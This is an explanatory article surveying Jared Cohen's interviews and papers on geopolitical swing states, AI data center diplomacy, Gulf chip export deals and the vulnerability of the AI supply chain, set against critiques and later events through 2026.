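# Jared Cohen's interviews and podcast appearances on AI and geopolitics

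## Who is Jared Cohen, and what did he mean by "geopolitical swing states" in 2023?

Jared Cohen is president of global affairs at Goldman Sachs and co-heads its Global Institute, which advises clients on geopolitics and technology. He served on the State Department's policy planning staff from 2006 to 2010 and advised Condoleezza Rice and Hillary Clinton, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jared Cohen* profile. He then became Google's first director of ideas and chief adviser to Eric Schmidt, with whom he wrote *The New Digital Age*. In 2016 he founded Jigsaw, a research unit inside Google's parent company, Alphabet. He joined Goldman as a partner in 2022.

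Since 2023 Cohen has argued that the rivalry between the United States and China gives bargaining power to a group of countries that both need. He calls these countries geopolitical swing states, after the American states that either party can win and that decide presidential elections. AI grew from a small part of the argument to a large one during 2023.

Cohen makes the case mostly in conversation. Goldman Sachs' podcast *Exchanges* carried an early version in *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (2023), followed by *Uncharted territory*, a discussion with the political-risk consultant Ian Bremmer, and *How AI could impact geopolitics* (2024), an episode on where AI infrastructure gets built. He has also been a guest of CAFE, the company behind the lawyer Preet Bharara's podcasts, and appeared on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* and *FP Live*, from the magazine Foreign Policy.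 He has given television interviews and talks as well. He spoke at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), at an event on generative AI and swing states, and he and his co-head George Lee spoke to California's public pension fund, CalPERS, in *The New Operating Environment*.

Cohen speaks in all of these as an officer of Goldman Sachs, which has a commercial interest in geopolitics. Its *Global Institute* page offers clients strategic advice and "commercial opportunities". When the bank launched the institute in autumn 2023, CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world* described the aim as profiting from clients' demand for information about world events. Some of the governments Cohen discusses are the bank's business partners, or the bank hopes they will be. In March 2023 he said that talking to Gulf states about their ambitions "opens the door to a whole new pipeline"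 of joint work, and Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025) records him interviewing Qatar's prime minister at the bank's New York summit.

Some of the interviewers also have ties to Goldman. Bharara told listeners that Goldman is a client of his law firm. The *FP Live* episode of April 2025 and another from that June, *Can China Catch Up on AI?*, belong to a series "brought to you by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute". This is a reason to watch which countries Cohen picks as examples and how gently he treats them, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

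| Date | Outlet and program | With | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2023 | Goldman Sachs, *Exchanges* | Allison Nathan (host), George Lee | Swing states, critical technologies |
| Mid-2023 | CAFE, *Stay Tuned in Brief* | Preet Bharara (host) | Cohen's May 2023 paper |
| Autumn 2023 | CNN, *Before the Bell* (text) | No other guest | Why the bank set up the institute |
| 14 December 2023 | Goldman Sachs, *Exchanges* | Allison Nathan (host), Ian Bremmer | Geopolitics for companies and investors |
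| 25 November 2024 | Goldman Sachs, *Exchanges* | No other guest | Data center diplomacy |
| Early 2025 | Bloomberg, *Odd Lots* | Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway (hosts), George Lee | Trump, Europe, the Gulf, AI |
| April 2025 | Foreign Policy, *FP Live* | No other guest | AI's risks and benefits, swing states |
| June 2025 | Foreign Policy, *FP Live* | George Lee | China's chances in AI |
| July 2026 | CalPERS, presentation | George Lee | Geopolitics, technology and markets |

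### The March 2023 interview

Cohen and Lee spoke with Nathan when their unit was still called the Office of Applied Innovation. Cohen began with the countries that had gained from globalization but were still discontented. The United States has the dollar, China has a large share of the world's supply chains, and Russia has gas and food. He said each had exploited its position, and no country or international body had been able to arbitrate. He expected the tension to keep getting worse. To compete, he said, the great powers would have to "court and thwart" other countries, and those countries would have unusual freedom of action for about ten years.

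Cohen sorted these states by what they offer. Norway, Singapore and the wealthy Gulf states have capital they are willing to invest abroad. India (pharmaceuticals, cheap labor), Indonesia (nickel), Brazil (farm goods) and the Gulf states (energy) have a special role in supply chains. Mexico and Vietnam have made themselves attractive to companies that want to relocate production.

A country that both powers need has reason to pursue multi-alignment, because it can ask something of each and would lose that leverage once it committed to one. This is why Cohen claims that going "all in" with either power is not in such a country's interest.

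The swing states' leverage depends on how hostile Washington and Beijing are to each other. Cohen told Bharara that these states would find it harder to press their advantages if tensions subsided. In his paper that May, he added that if the two powers went to war, other countries would make choices based on survival rather than preference. The leverage therefore exists only between these extremes. Cohen concedes that the power of these states may be "unsustainable, or even fleeting".

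Much of the interview was about technology, but little of it was about AI. Lee explained generative AI. He said older AI was everywhere but out of sight, in things like Netflix recommendations, whereas people could now talk directly to a large language model through ChatGPT. Cohen mentioned AI alongside quantum computing and semiconductors, as examples of labels that he thought mattered less than the reasons a technology becomes critical.

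He gave four such reasons: the technology has clear consequences for national security; it is an accelerant, meaning that dominance in it makes other technologies easier to build; it is a choke point for some part of the economy; or it comes with a competitive moat (the bank's transcript has "mode"), so that a lead in it puts a country far ahead in other fields. His definitions of an accelerant and a moat are hard to tell apart. He wanted to keep the contest narrow because he thought a total decoupling of the two economies was neither feasible nor in either country's interest. But AI, the technology with the widest reach, plausibly meets all four tests, as do the chips it runs on, which would make the contest broader than he intended.

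Cohen forecast "competitive coexistence", a long contest that neither side wins outright. As evidence, he said that officials he met on his travels seldom told him their governments would adopt the Chinese model or the American one, and wanted a "cocktail" of whatever technologies were most efficient. These officials, whom he did not name, were describing what they would like. Whether they can have it depends on the sellers, who may require buyers to keep the rival out.

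### The May 2023 paper and the Bharara interview

Cohen's *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, published on 15 May 2023, defined the term, which the March interview had not done. It describes swing states as relatively stable countries with global agendas independent of Washington and Beijing, and enough economic leverage to side with one or the other depending on the issue. Cohen explained the paper to Bharara soon after Narendra Modi's visit to Washington in June.

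That definition excludes unstable countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the world's largest cobalt deposits, but Cohen leaves it out because of conflict and corruption. Guyana, with up to 11 billion barrels of recoverable oil, might qualify one day if it manages the revenue well.

The paper keeps the three groups from March and adds developed economies whose leaders have global visions but work within constraints. Cohen's examples for Bharara were France and Germany, European Union members that want access to Chinese manufacturing and sometimes depart slightly from the bloc's common position. He called this category "a little more of a complicated one". It fits poorly with the other three because a leader's ambitions can end at the next election, while nickel, cash and a border with the United States are more lasting. Three of the leaders Cohen discusses in this category, Olaf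 Scholz, Yoon Suk Yeol and Fumio Kishida, have since left office.

India is Cohen's model swing state. It stayed neutral when Russia invaded Ukraine, which made it awkward for the Biden administration to present the war as democracy against autocracy. Cohen told Bharara that India could risk this because it knew Washington needed it against China. It also had reasons to stay close to Moscow, including discounted oil and weapons. Cohen's figures were sometimes looser in speech than in the paper, as when he told Bharara that India gets roughly 90% of its weapons from Russia, while the paper gives only "a significant portion" of arms imports.

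When Bharara asked whether the swing states might form a coalition, Cohen didn't think so. Members of the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement had wanted to band together, he said, whereas swing states would "go it alone" and cooperate only on particular issues where they benefited. He added that some would swing too hard and suffer for it later. He therefore advised Washington to write a separate strategy for each country and not to push so hard that a partner such as Saudi Arabia moves the other way.

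### A prediction, or a new name for middle powers?

A week after the paper appeared, Abu Dhabi's The National published *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023), which treated the paper as sound advice to the bank's clients and used it to warn that Europe's carbon border tax could alienate countries Europe needs. Three analysts at the forecasting firm Geopolitical Futures also devoted a podcast to the paper, *Geopolitical Swing States*, in which they discussed which countries belong in the group and how they shift the balance between the great powers.

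Both the phrase and the idea predate Cohen's paper. *Global Swing States* (Kliman and Fontaine, 2012) had applied almost the same name to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. Cohen's paper quotes Richard Fontaine on NATO but does not mention that report. The German Marshall Fund, which had helped produce the report, revived the concept in the same month as Cohen's paper and noted that people sometimes call such countries middle powers. CSDS (2026), a Brussels research center, traces that term to nineteenth-century Europe and asks whether it has any serious use in policy.

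Cohen changed the test for membership, which made the list much longer. When Fontaine's think tank returned to the subject, it named six countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey (CNAS, 2025). Cohen illustrates his categories with more than twenty, including Bangladesh and Sweden. A category that wide risks making his theory hard to disprove, since some member will always be doing what it predicts.

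The main published critique is by Mohammed Soliman, in *Pivotal States, Not Swing States*, from 2024. Soliman praises Cohen's criteria but objects to the name, which implies that these countries must eventually pick the American side or the Chinese and Russian one. This is weak as a criticism of Cohen, who says repeatedly that they will not pick. Soliman's other objection does more damage. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American security guarantees, so their room to maneuver is small whatever they own, and he would strike them off. (He is not quite consistent about it, and later lists Taiwan among countries that could become pivotal.)

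Australia illustrates the problem, because an observer could not have predicted from its minerals whether it would hedge between the United States and China or take a side. Cohen names it as a country whose importance will grow as the West looks for minerals outside China, so it has the kind of asset that should let it play both sides. But *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, describes how Australia gave up hedging and joined the United States in balancing against China. The article attributes this change to an international setting that had become less uncertain and less permissive.

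The economic categories also leave out domestic politics. The political scientist Paul Staniland (2025), in *My new report from Carnegie on major powers and swing states*, finds that some politicians in swing states put great-power rivalry at the center of their strategy, while others ignore it. Two countries with the same leverage may therefore use it quite differently. *When Hedging Fails*, a study in a Cambridge series on international relations, finds that keeping options open worked better for some smaller powers than for others and harmed certain states, which fits Cohen's warning about states overplaying their hands.

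Cohen's forecast that swing states would act alone faces a challenge from Canada, another country in the paper. SLDinfo's *Testing Middle Power Theory* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers at Davos to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". His speech alone doesn't amount to a bloc, and Cohen had allowed for so much cooperation on single issues that only a standing alliance of swing states would clearly prove him wrong.

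The best defense of Cohen's category is that it ranks countries by how hard they are to replace, while talk of middle powers usually starts from size and standing. His test picks out Qatar, Norway and the Netherlands, none of them large. It also yields a checkable prediction that great powers will spend effort and money on countries that hold a scarce input, and will tolerate behavior from them that they would punish elsewhere. American tolerance of India's purchases of Russian oil in 2023 fit this prediction. Read this way, the category is more than a new name for middle powers. It is a fair guide to which countries great powers will court, though a poor guide to how those countries will respond.

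### AI joins the argument

By mid-2023 Cohen was explaining generative AI himself. He told Bharara that the United States had started with a three-decade lead in technology, but that the contest had ended in something like a tie in most areas other than semiconductors. He called generative AI a "lifeline" for the United States. He said American export controls of October 2022 had left China short of GPUs, the chips that train large models, while Beijing's censorship kept developers from training on the whole internet and officials disliked systems whose output they could not predict. He also suggested that generative AI might be "the decisive battle" in the wider technology contest, because it speeds up every other technology. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in March that he expected no winner.

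Cohen thought the effect on swing states would depend on how the technology developed. If huge proprietary models gave the best results, countries would need access to someone else's models. If smaller open models trained on specialized data did as well, the benefits would spread more widely and cheaply. His "personal bias" was toward small models. Six months later, he and Lee still called the question pivotal, but wrote that ever-larger models "should be the default assumption".

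In *The generative world order*, published on 14 December, Cohen and Lee (2023) call the United States and China the two AI superpowers and argue that swing states can still shape the technology. They name eight as the key players: the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India.

The criteria are new. A country now counts if it has one or more of the following:

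- the economic or regulatory power to shape innovation worldwide;
- a distinctive base of AI technology and talent;
- companies that control a choke point in the AI supply chain;
- a clear national strategy, with the will and the capital to carry it out.

Taiwan makes 90% of the leading-edge chips that advanced AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs $330 million or more. Britain ranked third for private AI investment and Israel fourth. India had built a digital identity system covering more than 1.4 billion people.

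The new criteria changed the list of swing states. Britain and Israel, which were not on it in May, are now included. Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Vietnam, all prominent in the earlier interviews, are not among the eight, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Norway appear only as countries with the assets to join later. Cohen and Lee also soften the forecast that these states will go it alone, and expect some to form "innovation blocs" with a great power or with each other. They expect places with plentiful energy to have an advantage because they can attract data centers, whose location Cohen made a main topic a year later. In December 2026 the bank returned to the AI industry's suppliers in a report that describes their influence as growing, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026).

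Soliman's objection applies more strongly to this list than to the one from May. Most of the eight are American allies or depend on Washington for their security, and they have not swung on advanced chips, the area where they matter most. Cohen and Lee themselves report that Washington coordinated its export controls with Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch had some say over timing, but that is much less than the freedom to side with either power. Chinese firms used the roughly eight months between the Dutch government's announcement and the start of its controls to rush in orders for equipment.

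The United Arab Emirates fits the original idea far better. It had bought thousands of advanced chips, mostly from Western countries, hired AI staff from both China and Israel, and built its own Arabic-language models. Cohen and Lee write that it was reportedly positioning itself as both a complement and a competitor to the two superpowers, and that Washington and Beijing were each trying to persuade Emirati companies to cut ties with the other side. Cohen had been told in March that everyone wanted the cocktail, but he and Lee end by conceding that AI may force other countries to choose between the two.

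## Why does he say that geopolitics will decide where AI data centers are built?

In late 2024 Cohen shifted his focus from the countries that supply AI's inputs to the countries that host its data centers. He used the term "data center diplomacy" for using foreign policy to decide which countries host them. The phrase first appeared in his article for *Foreign Policy*, which he discussed with CNBC the same week. His fullest spoken explanation was in a 25 November interview with Nathan for the Goldman Sachs podcast *Exchanges*. He argued that the United States cannot build enough data centers at home, so some of its AI infrastructure must go abroad, and that governments will choose the host countries.

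### From a power shortage to foreign policy

Cohen thinks American leadership in AI depends on whether data center construction can keep up with demand, because AI software has to run on hardware somewhere. He told Nathan that it could, "but not exclusively in the US".

Cohen didn't think money was the problem. He put the hyperscalers' planned spending on AI at roughly $1.1 trillion "on the higher end". CNBC's *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'* gave another Goldman figure, roughly $600 billion over the next three years for companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Cohen gave no period for his figure, so he may have been counting more years or quoting the top of a range.

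The United States lacked space and power. It had about 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers, and less than 3% of their capacity was vacant. Many ran ordinary cloud services. AI chips draw far more power in the same space, and Cohen thought converting the older buildings would be too expensive or impossible. New ones would need more than 35 gigawatts of additional electricity, mostly baseload power, which in his view ruled out solar and wind. The country had natural gas for the short term and could build nuclear plants for the long term. But getting that power to new sites meant overcoming local objections and slow permitting, on a grid that had suffered years of delayed maintenance. He thought Washington had 12 to 18 months to decide where the infrastructure would go.

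Data centers drawing 35 gigawatts all year would use about 307 terawatt-hours (35 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts total American generation in 2023 at about 4,300 terawatt-hours. Cohen's figure is therefore about 7% of the total, and a little less in practice, because data centers don't run at full capacity all year. The difficulty is adding that much capacity fast enough. By one estimate the paper cites, the United States added only around 50 gigawatts of baseload-equivalent capacity between 2000 and 2023, and Cohen was asking for 70% of that again for AI alone.

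Cohen's argument is weakest where it moves from power to geopolitics. He told CNBC that "nations, not nature" would determine where the infrastructure goes. He was contrasting data centers, which can be built in many places, with oil, which a country either has or doesn't have. But his own case for the Gulf states relies heavily on nature, since he cites their cheap energy, empty land and coastlines. Companies' interests also matter, because governments can block a data center by withholding chips or permits but can't make a company build one. When Nathan asked whether American companies supported building in the Gulf, Cohen said it was "early days". He thought Gulf leaders would like companies to see value in building there for its own sake, apart from whatever else they wanted from the region.

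### Three places to build

Cohen saw three places where the United States could put its overflow, none of which he thought was great.

| Hosts | Cohen's examples | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic allies | Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia, France | Washington need not worry about their loyalty | The same local fights over power as in the United States, and a poor record of building huge projects quickly |
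| Developing countries with cheap power | Indonesia, Malaysia | Cheap baseload power | Some capacity would very probably go to China |
| The Gulf | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates | Cheap energy, land, capital, fast construction, and coastlines that help with cooling | No one can be sure which side they will be on in ten years |

He guessed that data centers would be built in a mix of democratic allies and the Gulf, with a bias toward the Gulf. He expected this bias to grow under Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election three weeks earlier. He also said he would be very surprised if a deal for Saudi Arabia to normalize relations with Israel did not include chips.

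Cohen treats countries' ties to China unevenly. He all but rules out Indonesia and Malaysia because of them. Yet he says China is the Gulf states' largest trading partner, and he treats the same worry there as a question for the next decade. His reason is that several Gulf governments, under American pressure, had torn out Chinese-made hardware to qualify for chips. That is real evidence about the Gulf, but he doesn't ask whether the same pressure would work in Indonesia or Malaysia, where Washington controls the same chips. Goldman's business interests in the Gulf are a reason to examine this part of his argument closely.

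### The "binary choice"

Nathan then asked why the Gulf states wouldn't work with China. Cohen's theory implies that they should, because swing states gain by playing both sides. Cohen replied that they might lose that advantage in AI, because a country can't build infrastructure for advanced AI without GPUs, and the U.S. government decides who gets them. So "in the short and medium term, it's a binary choice" between the United States and China, and each of the Gulf states was leaning toward the United States. He limited this claim to AI that needs the most advanced chips.

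This is a large concession, because it means his theory doesn't cover the technology he considers most important. The Gulf states still have things to bargain with, and Cohen lists capital, energy, land, fast construction and regulators who answer to the ruler. CNBC noted that Gulf sovereign funds had also become major backers of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These advantages get the Gulf states better terms from Washington, but don't let them buy from both sides.

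Cohen worries that, in the longer term, leverage will pass to the host countries once the machines are on their soil. This is only partly convincing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, and that AI systems in a local data center fall behind without updates from the provider. A Gulf government that switched its allegiance to China would soon have aging equipment, unless China could replace it. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI capacity could do real damage by threatening to take it offline.

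A lot therefore depends on what China can supply. Cohen told Nathan, much as he had told Bharara in 2023, that generative AI was a lifeline for the United States after its technology race with China had ended in a tie. He added that the race was tied because the two countries had competed under different conditions, most of which favored China.

He also described how China was responding to its shortage of GPUs. Its developers were trying to do more with less energy and computing power, which he called "an impressive R&D story" with uncertain results. He said this two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek made such efforts front-page news. China was also spending $6.1 billion on data center hubs and investing heavily in nuclear power. Cohen said the hubs were "around the world", apparently a slip, because they are inside China. They are part of a program called Eastern Data, Western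 Computing, which CNBC called a national initiative.

The United States is short of electricity, while China is short of AI chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, but its output of AI chips in 2025 was probably only 1 to 4% of America's. Gulf states have to choose between the two countries partly because Washington makes them, and partly because Beijing has so few chips to sell them. If Chinese chip production catches up, Gulf states could start dealing with both countries on AI as well.

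### The Gulf agreements of 2025 and 2026

Cohen was right about the direction of American policy. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) traces the deals to Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, when the Emirates unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At its center is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms. That November, the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, which the Saudi government backs. Washington approved the Saudi exports even though Saudi Arabia had not normalized relations with Israel, so it was more willing to export chips than Cohen's scenario implied.

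In July 2026 the United States further eased chip exports to the Emirates. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, could now obtain advanced chips without a license. The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati help in that year's war, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

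The Emirates won this by moving closer to Washington, as Cohen's "binary choice" predicts. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* also describes the Gulf partnerships as tying the region's digital infrastructure to American technology instead of Chinese alternatives. But Washington gave up some control over the supply of chips when it waived licenses, and that control was Cohen's reason for calling the choice binary. It could tighten the rules again. In November 2026 members of Congress were pressing to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, although Soliman, who criticized Cohen's term "swing states", told Hancock that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments.

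The quantities are smaller than the announcements suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the previous version, drew a little over 200 megawatts at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 megawatts, or 7% of what Stargate UAE is meant to reach. Humain has said it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), Humain's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer.

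Even the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cover only a seventh of the 35 gigawatts that Cohen said the United States needed. The six Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, so running all 35 gigawatts there would take about 38% of their electricity. They could host some of this capacity, but not most of it without hugely expanding their grids.

### Spending and the American grid

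Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is more than CNBC's 2024 figure for three years of spending, though the new figure covers all capital spending, not only AI.

Much of the investment has stayed in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and in June 2026 they still described it as dominating data center construction. Cohen's 12-to-18-month period had ended by then without a mass move abroad.

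One reason is that companies found a way to power data centers without relying on the grid. Cohen had called natural gas the obvious short-term fuel but saw moving the power to the data centers as the obstacle. Companies can shorten that distance by putting gas turbines beside their data centers. xAI did this in Tennessee, with about 460 megawatts of turbines. OpenAI also used turbines at Abilene, where the first phase had power in 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such on-site power can save a year or more. They consider it a stopgap because it costs more than grid power and works poorly for the very largest sites, and one big manufacturer has sold out of turbines through 2028. Trump nonetheless demands it, and Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026) quotes him as saying that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their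 own electricity".

Cohen's diagnosis of the grid itself has held up well. Mills (2026), in *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns*, describes a report from Goldman's investment bankers, who have a stake in financing such projects. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage were waiting for a grid connection in October 2026, more than twice the country's installed capacity, though developers may never build many of these projects. The median project takes about five years from application to operation. Developers had canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects since January, and Goldman linked 76 of those cases directly to local opposition.

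That opposition has also reached national politics. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped Democrats in the November 2026 midterm elections. That same month, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House. Cohen was right that power would be the bottleneck and that the cause would be largely political, but he expected the bottleneck to push construction abroad sooner than it has.

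### Carnegie's case for building in democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree with Cohen that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should work with the Gulf. Unlike Cohen, they want a loose coalition of democracies to host most of what the United States can't. They warn against relying too much on Gulf autocracies.

They base part of this on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries over 12 years. The most important factor in the model is "time to power", or how soon a data center can start running. A one-year delay costs an American data center about $543 million, or roughly 5.5% of its value, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double. This weakens the argument for building in Indonesia and Malaysia to get cheap power, though neither country is among the ten modeled.

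The estimate doesn't weaken the argument for the Gulf. The Emirates rank first, with about 22 months from project approval to operation, against 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. But their advantage over the United States is worth only 3.5% of a data center's value, and the estimate leaves out the war with Iran. In the scenario for a prolonged war, the Emirates drop to sixth place. Finland, Canada and India rank just behind the United States, and all three would overtake it if American projects slipped by a year. Cohen's claim that democracies have no record of building quickly enough is too sweeping.

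The model can't fully resolve Cohen's doubts about democracies, though, because its timelines are biased in their favor. The timelines begin after a project has its main permits, and local opposition often kills projects before that point. They also assume a reasonably friendly location within each country, such as Texas.

The other arguments for building data centers in democracies are strategic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the Gulf states have uncomfortably close ties to Beijing and that their data centers are tempting military targets, as Iranian strikes on Amazon facilities in March 2026 showed. Data centers in the Gulf also can't do the computing that other countries' privacy laws require to be done domestically. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, but homes and factories already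 use most of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves report waits for a grid connection of up to seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands.

Cohen is more persuasive on what can happen quickly, and Carnegie on where most of the capacity could eventually go, because the Gulf's power supply is too small to support it. Neither planned for an American president who objects to building abroad at all. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. His reason was that "China will take all of them", a fear that Cohen had voiced mainly about Indonesia and Malaysia. The only project Trump singled out was in Finland, a democratic ally near the top of Carnegie's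 ranking.

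## What did he add in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026 Cohen talked less about where to put data centers and more about what could disrupt the AI industry. He discussed severed undersea cables in February 2025 and drone strikes on data centers in April 2026. He also changed his position on whether the Gulf states can play both sides in AI, then returned to his earlier one.

### Odd Lots, February 2025

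Cohen and Lee recorded Bloomberg's *Goldman's Jared Cohen and George Lee on the Unprecedented Shocks in Geopolitics* (2025) on 25 February. DeepSeek had recently alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, and Lee answered the questions about it. He called the engineering "impressive but not super extraordinary" and saw it as part of a steady run of improvements. He thought the license was more provocative, because it let almost anyone use and adapt the model for free. He found it ironic that a Chinese company had offered this while most American labs kept their models closed.

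When Weisenthal asked whether a country really had to win at AI to be powerful, Cohen cited the Gulf states. He said AI offered them "geopolitical mobility", a chance to rise quickly in international standing. He recalled that nobody considered Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the Emirates relevant to technology when he worked at Google. He claimed that no major AI deal now happened without one of them, but gave no figures. He didn't comment on DeepSeek in the discussion.

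He also explained why the change came when it did. After 2001, security dominated the Gulf's foreign relations, and its investment funds were secondary. New leaders took over around 2015 and wanted to diversify their economies. The pandemic and the return of great-power competition then let them put economic interests first. Cohen joked that the Gulf states had gone from "countries with sovereign wealth funds to sovereign wealth funds with countries".

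Cohen repeated several of the Gulf advantages he had listed for Nathan three months earlier and added two more, ambition and the ability to play both sides. The second contradicts the "binary choice" he had described to Nathan, and he didn't explain the difference.

He was much gloomier about Europe, which he said was starting to "evaporate geopolitically" for lack of economic growth. It had no part in negotiations on Ukraine or the Middle East. He said European leaders privately agreed with Washington about defense spending, migration and regulation, but many led coalitions that would collapse if they acted on those views. They also wanted larger defense companies, but without letting a neighbor's company absorb their own national champions. In 2023 Cohen had counted France and Germany as swing states, so he evidently thinks a country can lose that role through weak growth and fragile coalitions.

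Lee was more hopeful about Europe's place in AI. He pointed to France's mathematicians, its nuclear power and the AI company Mistral, but doubted that Europe could raise enough money for the infrastructure. By that November he was describing European countries as "key players in many aspects of the AI supply chain", according to Goldman Sachs. Lee's account of Europe's place in AI is the better one, because Europe makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

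Cohen said large investors were moving money out of Europe and into the United States, then worrying that they had too much there and looking for somewhere else. His favorite alternatives were Japan and India. Japan was spending more on defense, reforming how its companies treat shareholders, and gaining work as firms moved parts of the AI supply chain. India supplied the United States with medicines but needed Chinese ingredients to make them, so it avoided taking Washington's side on China except over India's border with China. He thought worse relations between Washington and Beijing would only help Japan and India, since they could deal with either power and had a long-term American commitment.

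That commitment is the weak part. Earlier in the same interview, Cohen had said that the Trump administration treated no bilateral relationship as special. In August 2025, Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. India was still hard to replace, but it was no longer the pocket of "certainty and predictability" that Cohen had recommended.

### Cables and chips

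Cohen's *FP Live* interview followed in early April 2025. *Foreign Policy* described the episode, *The Geopolitics of AI*, as covering AI's risks and benefits and the growing importance of swing states. The magazine also recommended Cohen's article "The AI Economy's Massive Vulnerability" and a piece on undersea conflict by Peter Dombrowski and Bruce Jones, which suggests that cables were one of the weak points he had in mind. He had made the case on *Odd Lots* six weeks earlier.

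Cohen told Bloomberg that about 95% of data travels through 750,000 miles of undersea cable, though the 95% figure usually refers to data that crosses borders. The cables carry $10 trillion of transactions a day and break about 150 times a year, a number he said was rising. Some breaks looked political. In November 2024, a Chinese ship dragged its anchor for 100 miles along the Baltic seabed and severed links between Sweden and Lithuania and between Finland and Germany. A month later, a ship from Russia's "ghost fleet" cut a cable between Finland and Estonia.

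After a cable is cut, an AI model keeps running in its data center, but customers beyond the break have to reach it over the remaining cables. They may notice only a short delay if those cables have spare capacity. Otherwise, traffic backs up and services slow down or become unavailable until a repair ship arrives. Banks and other businesses that use AI in their daily work would then lose it along with their ordinary data traffic.

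Cohen also sees a danger in cable repairs. He said the rules for repairs divide the ocean into zones and predate the technology contest between the United States and China. Chinese ships have the authority to repair a cable that breaks in the South China Sea, and he worries that a repair crew might introduce malware. The United States is in a stronger position in laying cables. Three companies, one each from the United States, Japan and France, have 87% of that market, and Washington has used incentives and threats to keep Chinese bidders out.

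Cohen's figure of 150 cable breaks a year also weakens his case for alarm, because at that rate a cable breaks somewhere every two or three days, and most people never notice. The serious risk is several cuts at once where many cables run close together, as in the Red Sea. Cohen said 14 cables there carry 90% of the data between Europe and Asia, and that a ship sunk by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, had cut two of them with its anchor. Data centers in the Gulf would send much of their European traffic along the same route. Cohen praised the Gulf as a place for AI in the same interview, but he didn't connect this to his warning about the Red Sea.

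He gave his fullest account of the chip supply at the Hudson Institute's public event *The Future of the Gulf* on 27 April 2026. He called Taiwan "more of a math problem than it is a military problem". Taiwan makes 93% of high-end chips and imports 98% of its energy, and the chipmaker TSMC alone uses 8 to 13% of the island's energy. China could therefore stop chip production by turning back fuel ships, without landing troops. He said China had simulated an energy blockade in the last days of December.

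A blockade would cause damage more slowly than a cut cable. Existing data centers would keep running, but new ones would have no chips, and operators couldn't replace worn-out equipment. Growth would stop first, and total capacity would shrink over the following years. No other country could quickly make up for the lost chips, whereas a repair ship can restore a cable. The timing would depend on Taiwan's fuel reserves, which Cohen left out of his calculation.

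The United States was blockading Iran when Cohen spoke. He worried that the blockade had set a precedent that the Chinese Communist Party would still remember in a few years, when investors had forgotten it.

### The Gulf before and after the war with Iran

At Goldman's November 2025 summit in London, Cohen co-led a session on geopolitics, while Lee ran the AI sessions. According to Goldman Sachs, Cohen described "a tale of two Middle Easts", one unstable and the other, mainly the Gulf states, "driving toward growth, technological innovation, and national transformations". Israeli and American strikes on Iran earlier that year had not changed this view, and the bank, in its account of the session, described the strikes as opening the way to more stability.

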